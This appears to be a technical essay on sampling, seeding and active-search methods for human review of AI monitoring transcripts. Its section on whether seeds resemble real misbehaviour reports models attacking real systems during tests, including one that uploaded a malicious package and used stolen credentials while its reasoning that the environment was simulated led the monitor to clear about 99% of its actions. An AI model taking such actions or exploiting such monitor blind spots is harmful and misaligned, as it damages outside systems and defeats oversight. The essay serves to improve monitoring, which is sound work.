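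How much human reading this saves depends on R², the share of the variation in human ratings that the judge predicts. In one of Kim's examples, R² is 0.7, and a study can get the precision of 200 human reviews from 65 human reviews and 2,000 AI ratings. More AI ratings would hardly help, because the study would still need at least 200 × (1 − R²), or 60, human reviews.

R² is usually low when the thing being judged is rare. In the example week, a transcript's band accounts for only about 11% of the variation in which flagged transcripts are bad. Transcripts in the high band are 100 times as likely to be bad as those in the low band, but most of them are still innocent. With an R² of 0.11, Kim's method saves at most 11% of the human reviews. It is better suited to measuring common things, such as how often a model's answers are unclear, than to counting rare harms.

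Kim also calculates what a team gains by varying the sampling rate according to how well the judge does on each type of item. The saving is up to 12.9% when R² is 0.8 for one type and 0.1 for the other, but barely 2% when R² is 0.6 and 0.3. These gains are much smaller than those of the square-root split because Kim assumes that human ratings vary equally in both types. Most of the square-root split's benefit comes from the enormous differences between suspicion bands in their share of bad items. A careless split can still more than double the number of reviews needed. With 500 items of each type and R² of 0.8 and 0.3, the best design needs 94 human reviews, while one that concentrates on the type the judge already handles well needs 195 for the same precision.

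### The square-root rule in airport screening

The physicist William Press derived the same square root for screening airline passengers in *Strong profiling is not mathematically optimal for discovering rare malfeasors*. He assumes that a population contains exactly one malfeasor, and that person i is the malfeasor with known probability pᵢ. At each check, the screeners pick person i with probability qᵢ. They keep no record of whom they have cleared, so they may check the same innocent person many times.

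If person i is the malfeasor, the screeners need 1/qᵢ checks on average to catch them. Averaging over everyone who might be the malfeasor gives

expected number of checks = sum of pᵢ / qᵢ.

With N people, uniform random checks set every qᵢ to 1/N, and the sum is N. Checking people in proportion to their risk sets qᵢ = pᵢ, and the sum is again N. This kind of profiling is therefore no better than ignoring risk, because screeners waste so many checks on the same high-risk innocent people. The sum is smallest when qᵢ is proportional to √pᵢ. Scientific American's *Face Value* explains that a person nine times as likely as the average traveller to be a terrorist should get three times as many screenings, if anyone can estimate such probabilities accurately.

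Suppose one bad transcript is hidden among the 10,000 flagged ones, with the same relative odds by band as in the example week. Finding it takes 10,000 reads on average under uniform or proportional sampling without memory, about 4,800 under Press's square-root rule, and about 1,240 if the team reads down the sorted list. Press's rule is the best policy only for searchers who can't sort the pool or remember what they have read, and a review team can do both.

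Hoogstrate and Klaassen (2013), in *Information Weighted Sampling for Detecting Rare Items in Finite Populations*, set out these assumptions and work through 16 versions of the problem. The versions differ in whether inspectors can put items in order, always recognise the target, avoid inspecting an item twice and remember past results. When inspectors can control the order, sorting by probability is best. When they cannot, and they inspect with replacement, imperfect recognition changes the best sampling rate to one proportional to √(pᵢ/sᵢ), where sᵢ is the probability of recognising the target when inspecting item i. Inspectors should therefore look more often at items where the target is harder to recognise.

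Another of their results suits the review of accounts, where one clean transcript does not clear the user. If inspectors can choose the order but may miss the target, they should always inspect next the item with the largest value of

pᵢ × (1 − sᵢ)ᵐ × sᵢ,

where m is the number of times they have already inspected it without success. Suppose account A has a 20% chance of being the bad one, account B has a 5% chance, and a review of either would expose it half the time. A starts at 0.1 and B at 0.025. After two clean reviews of A, its value has also fallen to 0.025, and B is an equally good choice. The result assumes that each look is independent. A careful user who hides misuse in the same way every time would fool the second look for the same reason as the first.

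Press later extended the airport model to a network of checkpoints with a limit on the total number of checks. Hoogstrate and Klaassen report that Meng found and corrected an error in the equations that allowed probabilities above 1. Meng also argued that, because someone may get through when checks are limited, it makes more sense to minimise the chance of that happening than the average number of checks needed to catch them. For a team that can read 200 transcripts in a single week, this goal again favours reading those with the highest scores.

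The square-root rule is still right for measurement, which doesn't require any of Press's assumptions about memory. For rare harms, the variance of the inverse-probability estimate is almost exactly the sum of pᵢ / πᵢ. Press's expected number of checks has the same form, so the same rule minimises both.

### What a clean sample can prove

Suppose the team reads n random transcripts from the unflagged traffic and finds nothing wrong. If a share p of that traffic were bad, the chance of a clean sample would be (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual 95% upper bound on p is the value that makes this chance 5%. Since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3, the bound is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three.

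After 200 clean reads, the bound is 1.5%, so the team can't rule out as many as 14,850 bad transcripts among 990,000, when the true number is 20. Those reads would use the whole weekly budget and have a 99.6% chance of finding nothing. Lowering the bound to near the true rate would take about 150,000 clean reads, or more than 14 years of the full budget. The team would be unlikely to get that many clean reads, because a sample of that size contains three bad transcripts on average.

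These figures assume that reviewers recognise every bad transcript they open. Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues (2026) allow for missed cases in *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks*. They built AI scanners that search transcripts of agents taking standard tests for signs that the test itself is flawed, such as a broken tool or a leaked answer. Assuming that people catch 80% of flaws and scanners catch 50%, they calculate that ruling out flaws in more than 5% of a benchmark's transcripts takes about 75 clean transcripts if people grade them and about 120 if a scanner does. Both numbers come from the rule of three, with n multiplied by the catch rate. By the same arithmetic, if people who catch 80% of bad transcripts read 200 and find none, the bound is 1.9%.

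Small balanced samples are even less informative than they look. If a team reads 25 flagged and 25 unflagged transcripts from each product and finds that ten of the flagged ones are bad, precision for that product could plausibly be anywhere from 23% to 59%. If the readers find no bad transcripts among the 25 unflagged ones, up to 11% of the product's unflagged traffic could still be bad, or 14% if readers catch only 80% of bad transcripts.

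A second AI system could read 300,000 unflagged transcripts in place of people. If it caught half the bad ones and wrongly flagged one innocent transcript in 1,000, people would check about 300 false alarms to find about three bad transcripts. That is less than two weeks' reading, which makes this far more practical than having people search unflagged traffic at random. But the team has to know that the second system catches half, and that it doesn't miss the same cases as the first.

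Lawyers use a similar procedure called an elusion test. In a large lawsuit, software ranks millions of documents by how likely they are to be relevant, and reviewers work down the list and stop at some point. To check whether they stopped too early, they read a random sample of the documents they set aside. The share of the sample that is relevant is the elusion rate. Multiplying that rate by the number of documents set aside estimates how many relevant ones were missed. Comparing that estimate with the number found gives an estimate of recall, the share of all relevant documents that the review found.

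When the discard pile is large, recall can be very poor even if the elusion rate is low. After a greedy week, the example team has 999,800 unread transcripts, of which 144 are bad. The elusion rate is only 0.014%, but the reviewers found just 22% of the bad transcripts. A team that reports an elusion rate should also report the estimated number of missed cases.

The test works better on the 9,800 flagged transcripts that nobody read. About 1.3% of those are bad, so a sample of 200 would contain two or three. A few weeks of sampling would show that the reviewers were leaving more harm in the flagged pool than they were finding.

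### Seeding the stream with known cases

Random reads fail on unflagged traffic because it contains so little harm. Seeding avoids this by adding known cases. A seeded transcript is a constructed bad transcript that the team puts into the stream to test whether the pipeline catches it. Since the team knows which transcripts are seeds, it can trace how far each one gets:

| Stage | What to record | Cost in human reads |
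|---|---|---|
| Choice of traffic to monitor | Share of seeds that the monitor receives | None |
| First monitor | Share of those that it flags | None |
| Second-stage filter | Share of flagged seeds that survive | None |
| Choice of what to read | Share of surviving seeds that reach the reading list | None |
| Human review | Share of seeds opened that the reviewer judges bad | One per seed |
| Escalation | Share of those that colleagues act on, and how soon | Staff time after the read |

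To test the automated stages, a team can run thousands of seeds through them and remove most from the reading list before anyone opens them. Testing the reviewers uses up reading time, because each seed they read takes the place of a real transcript. If the team replaces five high-band reads a week with seeds, it loses one expected find a week and has 100 results after 20 weeks. If the reviewers caught 80 of those seeds, their true catch rate is probably between 71% and 87%. The reviewers must not know which transcripts are seeds, or the test measures how carefully they read when they know someone is checking.

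GovAI recommends that companies publish results of this kind, including what fraction of model outputs they monitor in each type of deployment, what fraction of synthetic attacks the pipeline sends to human review, and what fraction of those the reviewers escalate. Multiplying the three gives an end-to-end catch rate. GovAI also wants companies to report the time between an attack and its detection, since even a perfect catch rate is of little use if the damage is done by then. It adds that synthetic attacks should resemble those a misaligned model might really make.

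Current reporting falls well short of this. According to GovAI, OpenAI reports that its monitor flagged every transcript that employees had flagged independently, which is weak evidence that the monitor catches most misbehaviour if employees notice only the obvious cases. The employees' reports are a sample with unknown inclusion probabilities, and the cases hardest to notice may have had almost no chance of being included.

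Seeds measure the monitor's catch rate, not the total number of bad transcripts, but a team can estimate that total by combining seeds with random reads. If random reads show that the flagged pool holds about 164 bad transcripts, and seeds show that the monitor flags 89% of bad transcripts, the estimated total is 164 / 0.89, or 184. But if the seeds are easier to spot than real cases and the monitor flags 98% of them, the same calculation gives 167, and the team would think the monitor had missed three bad transcripts when it had missed 20.

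### Whether seeds resemble real misbehaviour

Anthropic's experience suggests that this is a serious problem. In 2026 the company discovered that several of its models had attacked real systems during cybersecurity tests. According to the prompts, the models had no internet access, but a misconfiguration in the test environment gave them access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports the results of running transcripts of three of these incidents through part of the company's offline monitoring pipeline.

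The worst incident involved Claude Mythos 5, which uploaded a malicious software package to a public repository and used stolen credentials to enter a security vendor's database. The monitor flagged only about 1% of its actions. Mythos 5 had repeatedly written in its reasoning that the environment was simulated, which led the monitor to classify the activity as permitted. The monitor flagged about 50% of the actions when Anthropic removed the reasoning and left only the user's turns, the tool calls and their results.

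The monitor caught the other two incidents. It flagged about half of the actions Claude Opus 4.7 took during its attack. It also flagged an internal research model, but probably only because that model noticed the harm it had caused and wrote about it.

In February, Anthropic's monitor had flagged at least 91% of the constructed attacks in every test set. The comparison is loose because the February figures come from an older monitor and count whole attacks instead of single actions, and because the pipeline is meant mainly to catch catastrophic sabotage, though also extreme recklessness. Even so, someone writing a seed would probably have given the model a clearly bad intention, and might well not have thought of a case where the model reasons its way to the conclusion that nothing is real and the monitor accepts it.

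Real incidents therefore make good seeds. A team can plant copies with the names and details changed, with and without the model's reasoning, and with stronger or weaker evidence that the harm is real. If the monitor catches one version and misses another, the team has something specific to fix. These seeds test only for kinds of failure that somebody has already seen, so the catch rate on them probably overstates how often the monitor catches newer kinds.

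Seeds are also useful for building monitors, but a team should test the monitors with different seeds. Mohl and colleagues found few clear flaws in their natural transcripts, so they made synthetic examples for developing the scanners and left these out of the final performance figures. Their human graders could see the scanners' output when judging the test set. This helped the graders find flaws they might otherwise have missed, but it may also have biased their judgements towards that output.

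### Transcripts that were never in the pool

Every method so far takes the pool of transcripts as given. Anthropic's search for the incidents shows what happens when the pool is incomplete. Anthropic started with about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests in which it believed the model could have reached the internet. There were too many to read, and it wanted to disclose any incidents quickly, so it relied on AI agents to search them. It found three incidents and reported them on July 30.

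The search had missed a set of transcripts that also had internet access. Anthropic came across them in August while assembling material to share with METR, and they contained a fourth incident, from January 2026. Those transcripts had an inclusion probability of zero, so even a perfectly accurate manual review of all 141,000 others would not have found the incident.

Anthropic then widened the search to the 481 million transcripts described earlier, including many tests unrelated to cybersecurity. The wider scan found no other incidents as severe as the four already known, but it found all four again, so they in effect served as seeds. Four out of four is weak evidence, since a scan that catches only half of such incidents would still catch all four about 6% of the time. The incidents also all came from tests built by the same outside partner, so they are more alike than four independent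 cases would be. The breadth of the pool is the strongest reason to trust the result.

The first stage of that scan sent 9.2 million transcripts to the next stage and set aside the other 472 million or so. A random sample of those set aside would check that decision with little work. If an AI reader that never missed a case read 300,000 of them, chosen at random, and found nothing, the upper bound on missed cases would be 0.001%, or about 4,700 transcripts.

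A similar failure occurred when Anthropic ran contractor chats without its biological-weapons filters. According to The Next Web, the company's February Risk Report had not treated the platforms where contractors rate model outputs as a source of risk. Anthropic has since raised its assessment of the February risk from very low to low, and reasonably said the discovery made similar undiscovered problems more likely. A team can look for such gaps by comparing its list of monitored traffic with records kept for another purpose, such as computing bills or access logs, and investigating any model use that appears in only one of them.

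In October 2026, METR researchers Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes examined Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low as of July. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, they thought the claim was probably right, but mainly because the models had limited capabilities, and less because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version also made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

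Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they could judge the company's argument but not sample its transcripts. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it made no redactions. For the cybersecurity incidents, METR has an agreement, lasting at least eight weeks, that gives it access to transcripts from outside the incident period. METR could use that access to draw its own random sample and estimate what Anthropic's searches missed.

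## Choosing reviews that make later reviews better: active search

In active search, a team chooses transcripts one at a time and uses every verdict so far to make the next choice. A team that reads down a sorted list or draws a random sample can choose all its transcripts before it starts reviewing. Active search also involves planning ahead, so the team may choose a less suspicious transcript over the most suspicious one if the verdict would help it decide where to look next.

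*Bayesian Optimal Active Search and Surveying* (Garnett, Krishnamurthy and colleagues, 2012) defines active search as looking for positives in a finite pool of items with a fixed budget of queries, each of which reveals whether one item is positive. The utility of a search is the number of positives it finds. For a monitoring team, the items are flagged transcripts, the positives are the bad ones and a query is a human review. Under this definition, learning what bad transcripts look like has value only if it helps the team find more of them before the budget runs out.

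The searcher also needs a probability model, which gives each unread item's chance of being positive in light of the labels so far. Garnett and colleagues used a simple one that looks at an item's nearest neighbours, the 50 items most similar to it:

chance of being positive = (0.1 + number of positive neighbours found) / (1 + number of neighbours queried)

An item with no queried neighbours has a 0.1 chance of being positive. One positive neighbour raises it to 0.55, and one negative neighbour lowers it to 0.05. A monitoring team could replace the 0.1 with the transcript's own suspicion score, if the scores are calibrated. In the example week, a low-band transcript with a score of 0.002 would rise to 0.50 after reviewers found one bad neighbour, well above the high-band average of 0.20.

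### The optimal policy and a small example

Let D be the labels so far, k the number of reviews left and V(D, k) the number of further finds the team can expect if it chooses as well as possible. Then

V(D, k) = the maximum, over unread transcripts x, of [ p(x | D) + E V(D with x's label added, k − 1) ],

and V(D, 0) = 0. Here p(x | D) is the chance that x is bad, and E averages over the two verdicts that x might get. With one review left, nothing comes afterwards, so the best choice is the transcript most likely to be bad. Greedy review is therefore optimal for the last review of the budget, but not always for earlier ones.

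Suppose the pool contains plenty of isolated transcripts, each with a 0.30 chance of being bad, and the verdict on one doesn't change the odds for any other. Transcript B has a 0.25 chance of being bad, but it also has many near-duplicates. Each near-duplicate's chance of being bad rises to 0.9 if B turns out to be bad and falls to 0.03 if it doesn't.

| Reviews left | Expected finds, isolated transcripts only | Expected finds, B first |
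|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| 10 | 3.00 | 4.30 |

With ten reviews, reviewing B first contributes 0.25 expected finds. If B is bad, the team spends the other nine reviews on near-duplicates and expects 8.1 finds. If it is not, the team goes back to isolated transcripts and expects 2.7. The expected total is 0.25 + 0.25 × 8.1 + 0.75 × 2.7 = 4.30 finds.

If the team starts with B, it has a three in four chance of ending up slightly worse off, with 2.7 expected finds instead of 3.0, and a one in four chance of ending up with 9.1 expected finds. The team risks only one review, while the possible gain grows with the budget, so starting with B can be the right choice even if B is unlikely to be good. With ten reviews left, a 5% chance that B is good is enough to justify trying it.

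This reasoning would not lead the team to the ten unnamed cases in the example week. Suppose the low band consists of 700 groups of ten near-duplicates, and the ten cases form one of those groups. Reviewing one transcript from a random group has a 1 in 700 chance of finding one of the ten. A hit is worth about 7.3 finds, one from the review itself and 6.3 from the next nine reviews, which would each have a 0.9 chance of success instead of 0.2. The expected gain is about 0.01 finds, against 0.2 for a review in the high band, so active search stays in the high band. But if a user complaint or a random read turned up one of the ten, active search would move the other nine to the top of the list.

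### Why nobody can compute the optimal policy

To apply the recursion exactly, a computer has to consider every possible next transcript, both verdicts on it, every possible transcript after that, and so on. With n transcripts and k reviews, the work grows as (2n)ᵏ, which is about 10⁸⁶⁰ steps for 10,000 flagged transcripts and 200 reviews.

Garnett and colleagues therefore planned as though only two or three queries remained. Even so, choosing a single item from a pool of 38,079 papers by looking three queries ahead would have taken about 146 days. They reduced this to 15 seconds by calculating an upper limit on what each item could contribute and discarding every item whose limit was below the value of choosing the item most likely to be a target.

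A policy with a horizon of only two reviews can't distinguish a pair of linked transcripts from a group of 200. Garnett and colleagues proved that a policy with a longer horizon can outperform one with a shorter horizon by any factor, given a suitable pool.

A faster algorithm can't fully solve the problem either. In *Efficient Nonmyopic Active Search*, Jiang, Malkomes and colleagues (2017) proved that no policy running in polynomial time (roughly, a time that stays manageable as the pool grows) can guarantee any fixed fraction of the optimal policy's expected finds. Their proof constructs pools in which a small hidden set of items encodes the location of a large group of positives. A polynomial-time policy will almost certainly learn nothing about the hidden set, and without that information it has almost no chance of finding the large group. Real transcripts are unlikely to be arranged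 like this, but since no practical policy can have a guarantee that holds for every pool, the case for using one has to come from tests.

### Efficient nonmyopic search

Jiang and colleagues' own policy, efficient nonmyopic search (ENS), replaces the recursion with a shortcut. For each candidate x, it assumes that once x's label is known, the team will choose all its remaining reviews at once:

score of x = p(x) + E [ sum of the k − 1 highest probabilities among the other items, once x's label is known ]

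The figures in the table above are these scores. ENS chooses the item with the highest score, learns its label, updates the probabilities and recalculates the scores. Its last two choices are always optimal. Earlier choices are optimal if the remaining labels are independent once x's label is known. The reward for exploring shrinks as the budget runs down, so nobody has to decide in advance how much to explore.

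ENS needs a lot of computation, but in one set of tests, skipping candidates that had no chance of being chosen removed about 93% of the work and cut each run from about a day to about an hour. *Amortized nonmyopic active search via deep imitation learning* (2024) reduces the computation further by training a neural network to imitate this kind of policy.

### How much it finds

Jiang and colleagues tested ENS on three kinds of pool. In a citation network, the positives were papers from one machine-learning conference, NIPS. In a database of alloys, they were those that can form metallic glass. In 120 drug-discovery problems, they were compounds that bind to a given biological target, and the researchers ran these problems with two different chemical descriptions of the compounds. Every search started from one known positive and had 500 queries:

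| Pool | Share positive | Random (expected) | Random for half the budget, then greedy | Greedy | ENS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 39,788 papers | 5.5% | 28 | 104 | 141 | 189 |
| 118,678 alloys | 4% | 20 | 243 | 450 | 466 |
| Over 100,000 compounds, first description | Under 1.5% | Under 8 | 189 | 289 | 303 |
| Over 100,000 compounds, second description | Under 1.5% | Under 8 | 170 | 255 | 276 |

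ENS found 34% more positives than greedy search among the papers, but only 4% to 8% more elsewhere. The 34% figure may slightly overstate the advantage of looking ahead. In Garnett and colleagues' earlier test on a slightly different version of the same data, greedy search found 167 papers, and a search that looked three queries ahead found 187, or 12% more.

Greedy search in these tests re-sorts the pool after every label, unlike a team working through a list ranked on Monday. Re-sorting seems to matter more than planning ahead. For the drug problems, Jiang and colleagues also trained the same probability model on about 5,000 randomly chosen, labelled compounds and took its top 500 without further updates. These included 189 and 134 positives for the two descriptions, far fewer than greedy search found with a tenth of the labels. A team could get much of the benefit of active search by updating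 its list as verdicts come in.

Spending the first half of the budget on random items did worse than greedy search in every pool. Exploration helped only when the policy chose items whose labels would improve later choices.

ENS also starts slowly. In the search for papers, it was behind greedy search for about the first 80 queries, and in the drug problems it overtook a two-step policy only after about 200. It often leaves items that are very likely to be positive until the end, because they will still be available then. This delay is harmless in a search for alloys, but a transcript that is probably bad may come from a user who is still getting help with an attack. The utility function gives a find on Friday the same value as one on Monday. A team should therefore read urgent cases immediately and apply active search to the rest.

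### When several people read at once

ENS assumes that each verdict arrives before the next choice. If four reviewers work in parallel and the list updates after every verdict, the team in effect chooses about four transcripts at a time. If the team instead fixes the list on Monday, it chooses all 200 at once.

Jiang, Malkomes and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient nonmyopic batch active search*, studied what this costs. They proved that in some pools, choosing b items at a time cuts the finds of even the best policy by a factor that grows at least in proportion to b / log T, where T is the total budget. They then ran ten of the drug problems with 500 queries and various batch sizes:

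| Items chosen at a time | Greedy | ENS adapted to batches |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 270 | 295 |
| 5 | 268 | 301 |
| 25 | 257 | 289 |
| 50 | 240 | 281 |
| 100 | 208 | 264 |

Reviewing in small batches loses almost no finds, so a few reviewers can work in parallel. With batches of 100, greedy search lost 23% of its finds, and the advantage of ENS grew from 9% to 27%. Planning ahead is therefore most useful to teams that can't update their lists often.

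Greedy search does badly in large batches partly because it fills them with similar items. One remedy is to choose the items one at a time, assuming that each item already chosen is negative. This lowers the estimated chance that similar items are positive, so the batch becomes more varied, much as Chen and Karger's method varies search results. With batches of 100, a version of ENS built this way found 241 positives, compared with 149 when it assumed that each chosen item was positive.

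A simpler way to explore is to reserve part of each batch for the most uncertain items, those whose chance of being positive is closest to one half, and fill the rest with the items most likely to be positive. Jiang and colleagues tried nine ways of dividing the batch, and even the best one for each batch size did worse than plain greedy search.

### A cheap judge beside the human reviewer

A monitoring team can also have a language model label transcripts. The model is faster than a person but makes more mistakes. *Nonmyopic Multifidelity Active Search* (Nguyen, Modiri and Garnett, 2021) studies this arrangement with chemistry in mind, where a computer simulation can run alongside a laboratory experiment. While the slow, exact source labels one item, the fast, unreliable one labels k items. Only positives that the exact source confirms count as finds.

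Their policy, MF-ENS, extends the ENS shortcut. When it scores a candidate, it imagines that the fast judge will next label a batch of items, and that the exact judge will then take the most promising items all at once. The fast judge is most useful on items just outside that final group, where a positive label would move them in. With 300 exact labels, the searches found:

| Pool | Share of the fast judge's positives that are wrong | Exact judge alone | With 2 fast labels per exact label | With 5 fast labels per exact label |
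|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compounds, first description | 10% | 218 | 244 | 250 |
| Compounds, first description | 30% | 213 | 226 | 230 |
| Compounds, second description | 10% | 197 | 230 | 243 |
| Compounds, second description | 30% | 186 | 208 | 221 |
| Alloys | 10% | 279 | 290 | 294 |
| Alloys | 30% | 278 | 286 | 286 |

The fast judge increased finds by 3% to 23%, but it was unusually accurate. Nguyen and colleagues simulated it by taking the true labels, switching 10% or 30% of the positives to negative, and switching the same number of negatives to positive. Even with 30% switched, about 70% of the items it called positive really were, in drug pools where only about 0.5% of all items were positive. In the example week's flagged pool, only about a quarter of the transcripts marked as bad would be bad if the judge were a language model that caught 98% of bad transcripts and wrongly marked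 5% of innocent ones.

The simulated errors were also random, whereas a language model is likely to make the same mistake on similar transcripts. If it accepts an agent's reasoning that nothing in its environment is real, as Anthropic's monitor did with Mythos 5, it may clear every transcript with the same reasoning. A policy that learns from neighbours would then count one repeated mistake as many independent pieces of evidence.

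A language model can also be much faster than the tests assumed. If it can read all 10,000 flagged transcripts before the reviewers start, the team doesn't need to choose which ones to give it, and its verdicts serve as a second suspicion score. The team would still need to choose transcripts for more expensive investigations, such as METR's analysis of the Hugging Face incident, which cost roughly $300 per transcript.

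### Searching millions of transcripts

Scoring every item after every verdict becomes impractical for very large pools. Coleman, Chou and colleagues (2020), in *Similarity Search for Efficient Active Learning and Search of Rare Concepts*, score only the nearest neighbours of items that already have labels. They turn each item into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its content, so that similar items have similar numbers. An index can find an item's neighbours quickly without scanning the pool. Each time an item is labelled, they add its neighbours to the set they score.

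The tests used images, and each search started with five positives and 95 negatives. In a pool of 639,906 images where each target concept made up at most 0.2%, greedy search with 2,000 labels found 74.5% of the positives when it searched every image and 74.2% when it searched only neighbours, which were about 6% of the pool. In a pool of 6.8 million, both versions found about 35%, though the restricted version searched less than 1% of the images. In a pool of ten billion, the restricted version searched less than 0.1% of the images and found about 100 times as many positives as random sampling.

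This could help a monitoring team search traffic that the monitor did not flag. If reviewers confirm 40 bad transcripts, looking up the 100 nearest unflagged neighbours of each gives at most 4,000 candidates out of 990,000. An AI reader could check these instead of the whole pool, and would find cases that resemble known harm but scored just below the threshold.

It would not find harm unlike anything the team has seen. Coleman and colleagues got better results for compact concepts such as "monster truck" than for scattered ones such as "electric blue". *Active Covering* (Jiang and Rostamizadeh, 2021) analyses a similar method whose possible uses include moderating abusive content. The method labels a random sample, then repeatedly labels the item closest to any positive found so far. The paper proves that this can find every positive with far fewer labels than random search. The proof assumes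 that no positives are isolated outliers, which the paper says may be unrealistic for any procedure to find efficiently. It also requires the initial sample to contain a member of every separate group of positives. If every week were like the example week, a team that spent its whole budget on random flagged transcripts would need about 15 weeks for a 95% chance of finding even one of the unnamed cases.

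### Whether similar transcripts get the same verdict

Active search works only if one verdict helps predict others. None of the evidence so far comes from transcripts, and chemical compounds with similar structures may behave much more alike than sessions with similar text do.

The closest evidence comes from Broadwater and Broadwater (2026), *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery*. They ran 5,694 prompts from a safety benchmark five times each on two small language models. Because the models' answers vary at random, a prompt can produce five safe answers and still fail later. Of the 4,923 prompts that Qwen 2.5 7B answered safely all five times, 16% produced at least one unsafe answer in 150 further runs. To choose which prompts to test further, they trained a classifier on the five-run results and used it to rank the prompts by their content. In the top tenth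 of the ranking, 41% failed. For the other model, Gemma 3n E4B, the failure rate was 3.8% overall and 7.1% in the top tenth.

Ranking prompts by their similarity to the five most similar known failures did nearly as well for both models. Resemblance to known failures therefore helps predict language model failures, but less than the example with B assumed. If B's near-duplicates rose to 0.41 instead of 0.9, starting with B would yield 3.2 expected finds in ten reviews, barely more than the 3.0 from isolated transcripts.

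Real near-duplicates may be more alike than this, because Broadwater and Broadwater never ranked a prompt using results from other prompts with the same intent. The signal may also be distorted, because an AI judge decided which answers were unsafe, and it agreed with a human on only 80% of a sample of 200.

For transcripts, the choice of similarity measure probably matters a lot. If a thousand agents try to fix the same failing test and one of them deletes it, an embedding of the whole session could place all thousand close together because they share a topic and most of their code. Comparing what the agents did, such as the commands they ran on test files, would be more useful. A team can check a measure on its past reviews by testing whether the nearest neighbours of bad transcripts were bad more often than other transcripts with similar scores.

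### Wrong models, wrong labels and changing pools

Planning ahead relies on the probability model more than greedy search does, because it uses the model to predict how verdicts will change other probabilities. *Efficient nonmyopic active search with applications in drug and materials discovery* (Jiang, Malkomes and colleagues, 2018) acknowledges that planning ahead might hurt if the model is wrong, and leaves designing more robust policies as an open problem. Suppose the model predicts that 90% of B's near-duplicates will be bad if B is bad, but only 15% are. A team that commits to reviewing nine near-duplicates whenever B is bad will average 2.6 finds from ten reviews, fewer than the 3.0 it would get by ignoring B. If it updates the probabilities after each verdict, it will notice the mistake and lose less.

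Wrong verdicts can also mislead active search. If a reviewer wrongly clears B, the chance for its near-duplicates falls to 0.03 and the team may never open them. *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models* (2025) describes a similar problem in *active testing*, which estimates a model's accuracy by labeling a few chosen examples. The method failed on one dataset, and the researchers traced the failure to examples where the tested model had done extremely badly. Of the 45 worst, 75% had the wrong label, and the method worked again once the researchers removed the worst examples. A second person should therefore check any verdict that would move many other transcripts up or down the list.

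The theory also assumes a fixed pool, but real traffic changes every day. B's near-duplicates may stop arriving once the user behind them turns to something else, and a new model may fail in different places from the old one. *ProEval* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) found that language models tend to succeed or fail together on related questions, and used this to predict which inputs would make a new model fail. The paper warns, however, that results from dissimilar models can make the predictions worse. Its system groups models by past performance, learns only from those in the new model's group, and gives no performance estimate if that group has fewer than three models. A monitoring team could likewise give less weight to verdicts on an older model's transcripts until it has reviewed some from the new one.

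In a changing pool, the number of remaining reviews is also unclear. A team could count this week's 200 or the year's 10,400, and the larger number justifies more exploration. In the citation test, ENS found 31 papers in its first 100 queries when its budget was 100, but only 26 when its budget was 900. The sensible horizon is how long a verdict will stay useful, which may be days for a script that one account is running.

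### What a tenth copy is worth

Active search counts every positive equally, so most of the gain in the example with B comes from reading copies. If the team counts at most three finds from B's group and then moves on, the expected total with ten reviews falls from 4.30 to about 3.28. If it counts only the first, the total is 2.95, and the team would do better to skip B. *Nonmyopic Multiclass Active Search with Diminishing Returns for Diverse Discovery* (2022) uses a utility function that gives less credit for each further find of the same class, and proves that the problem remains just as hard to approximate.

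But the team may not need to read the near-duplicates. Once a reviewer confirms that B is bad, the company can suspend the account or fix the fault behind the whole group. Suppose B has nine near-duplicates and acting on a confirmed case deals with all of them. Reviewing B then deals with 2.3 bad transcripts on average. The team can spend its other nine reviews on isolated transcripts, which brings the average total to about 5.0 bad transcripts. If each near-duplicate has a 0.9 chance of being bad, about one in ten is innocent, so a team might rate-limit accounts automatically but have a person read a transcript before banning anyone.

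## Finding kinds of failure nobody has named: rare-category detection

Active search leaves the ten unnamed cases in the example week unread until something else finds the first of them. Rare-category detection looks for that first case. *Nearest-Neighbor-Based Active Learning for Rare Category Detection* (He and Carbonell, 2007) defines the task for a pool of items in which one class is very common and the others are rare. The goal is to find at least one item from every class while requesting as few labels as possible.

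Rare-category detection counts only the first example found in each class. A week of greedy review that finds 40 bad transcripts of two familiar kinds scores two, while a week that finds five bad transcripts, each of a different kind, scores five. This scoring makes sense if one example is enough to act on, as it often is for a monitoring team.

For rare-category detection, He and Carbonell assume that rare items resemble one another, so even ten of them may form a small, tight group. Outlier detection is a different task because outliers are usually scattered.

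### Looking for misfits inside each group

*Active Learning for Anomaly and Rare-Category Detection* (Pelleg and Moore, 2004) gives the example of a sky survey in which current theory explains 99.9% of the objects. Of the rest, 99% are odd for dull reasons, such as a satellite crossing the picture, and only 1% deserve more telescope time. An astronomer who looks at the strangest objects first will mostly see satellites and sensor faults.

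Pelleg and Moore's method uses a mixture model, which describes the pool as several overlapping clouds of points, called components. Showing the expert the items that the whole model fits worst can miss a rare class. In their example, 2,000 points form an X and a rare class of 100 points forms a small circle. A two-component model places one component along each line of the X. The points it fits worst are at the ends of the lines, while the circle lies where the model already predicts a fair number of points. Choosing the points that could belong to either component also misses the circle.

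Their own method, Interleave, looks for misfits within each component:

1. Fit the mixture model to all the items, using any labels collected so far.
2. Assign each item to the component it most probably belongs to.
3. Rank the items in each component from worst fit to best.
4. Take the worst-fitting item from each component in turn until there are enough for a round of labelling.
5. Have the expert label them, then refit the model and repeat.

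In the X example, two of the chosen points fell inside the circle, and labelling them was enough for the model to separate the classes perfectly. For real data, Pelleg and Moore added a background component for items that fit nowhere else. They took 20 items from it for every one they took from each of the other components.

Interleave found all seven classes in 43,500 Shuttle records in five rounds, while the next best method took 11. In a catalogue of 1.4 million sky objects, the smallest class had 24 members. With Interleave, an expert would have labelled about 250 objects before seeing one of them, whereas a random sample of 250 would have had a 0.4% chance of including one. But on Abalone, a noisy dataset, random selection seemed best in the long run.

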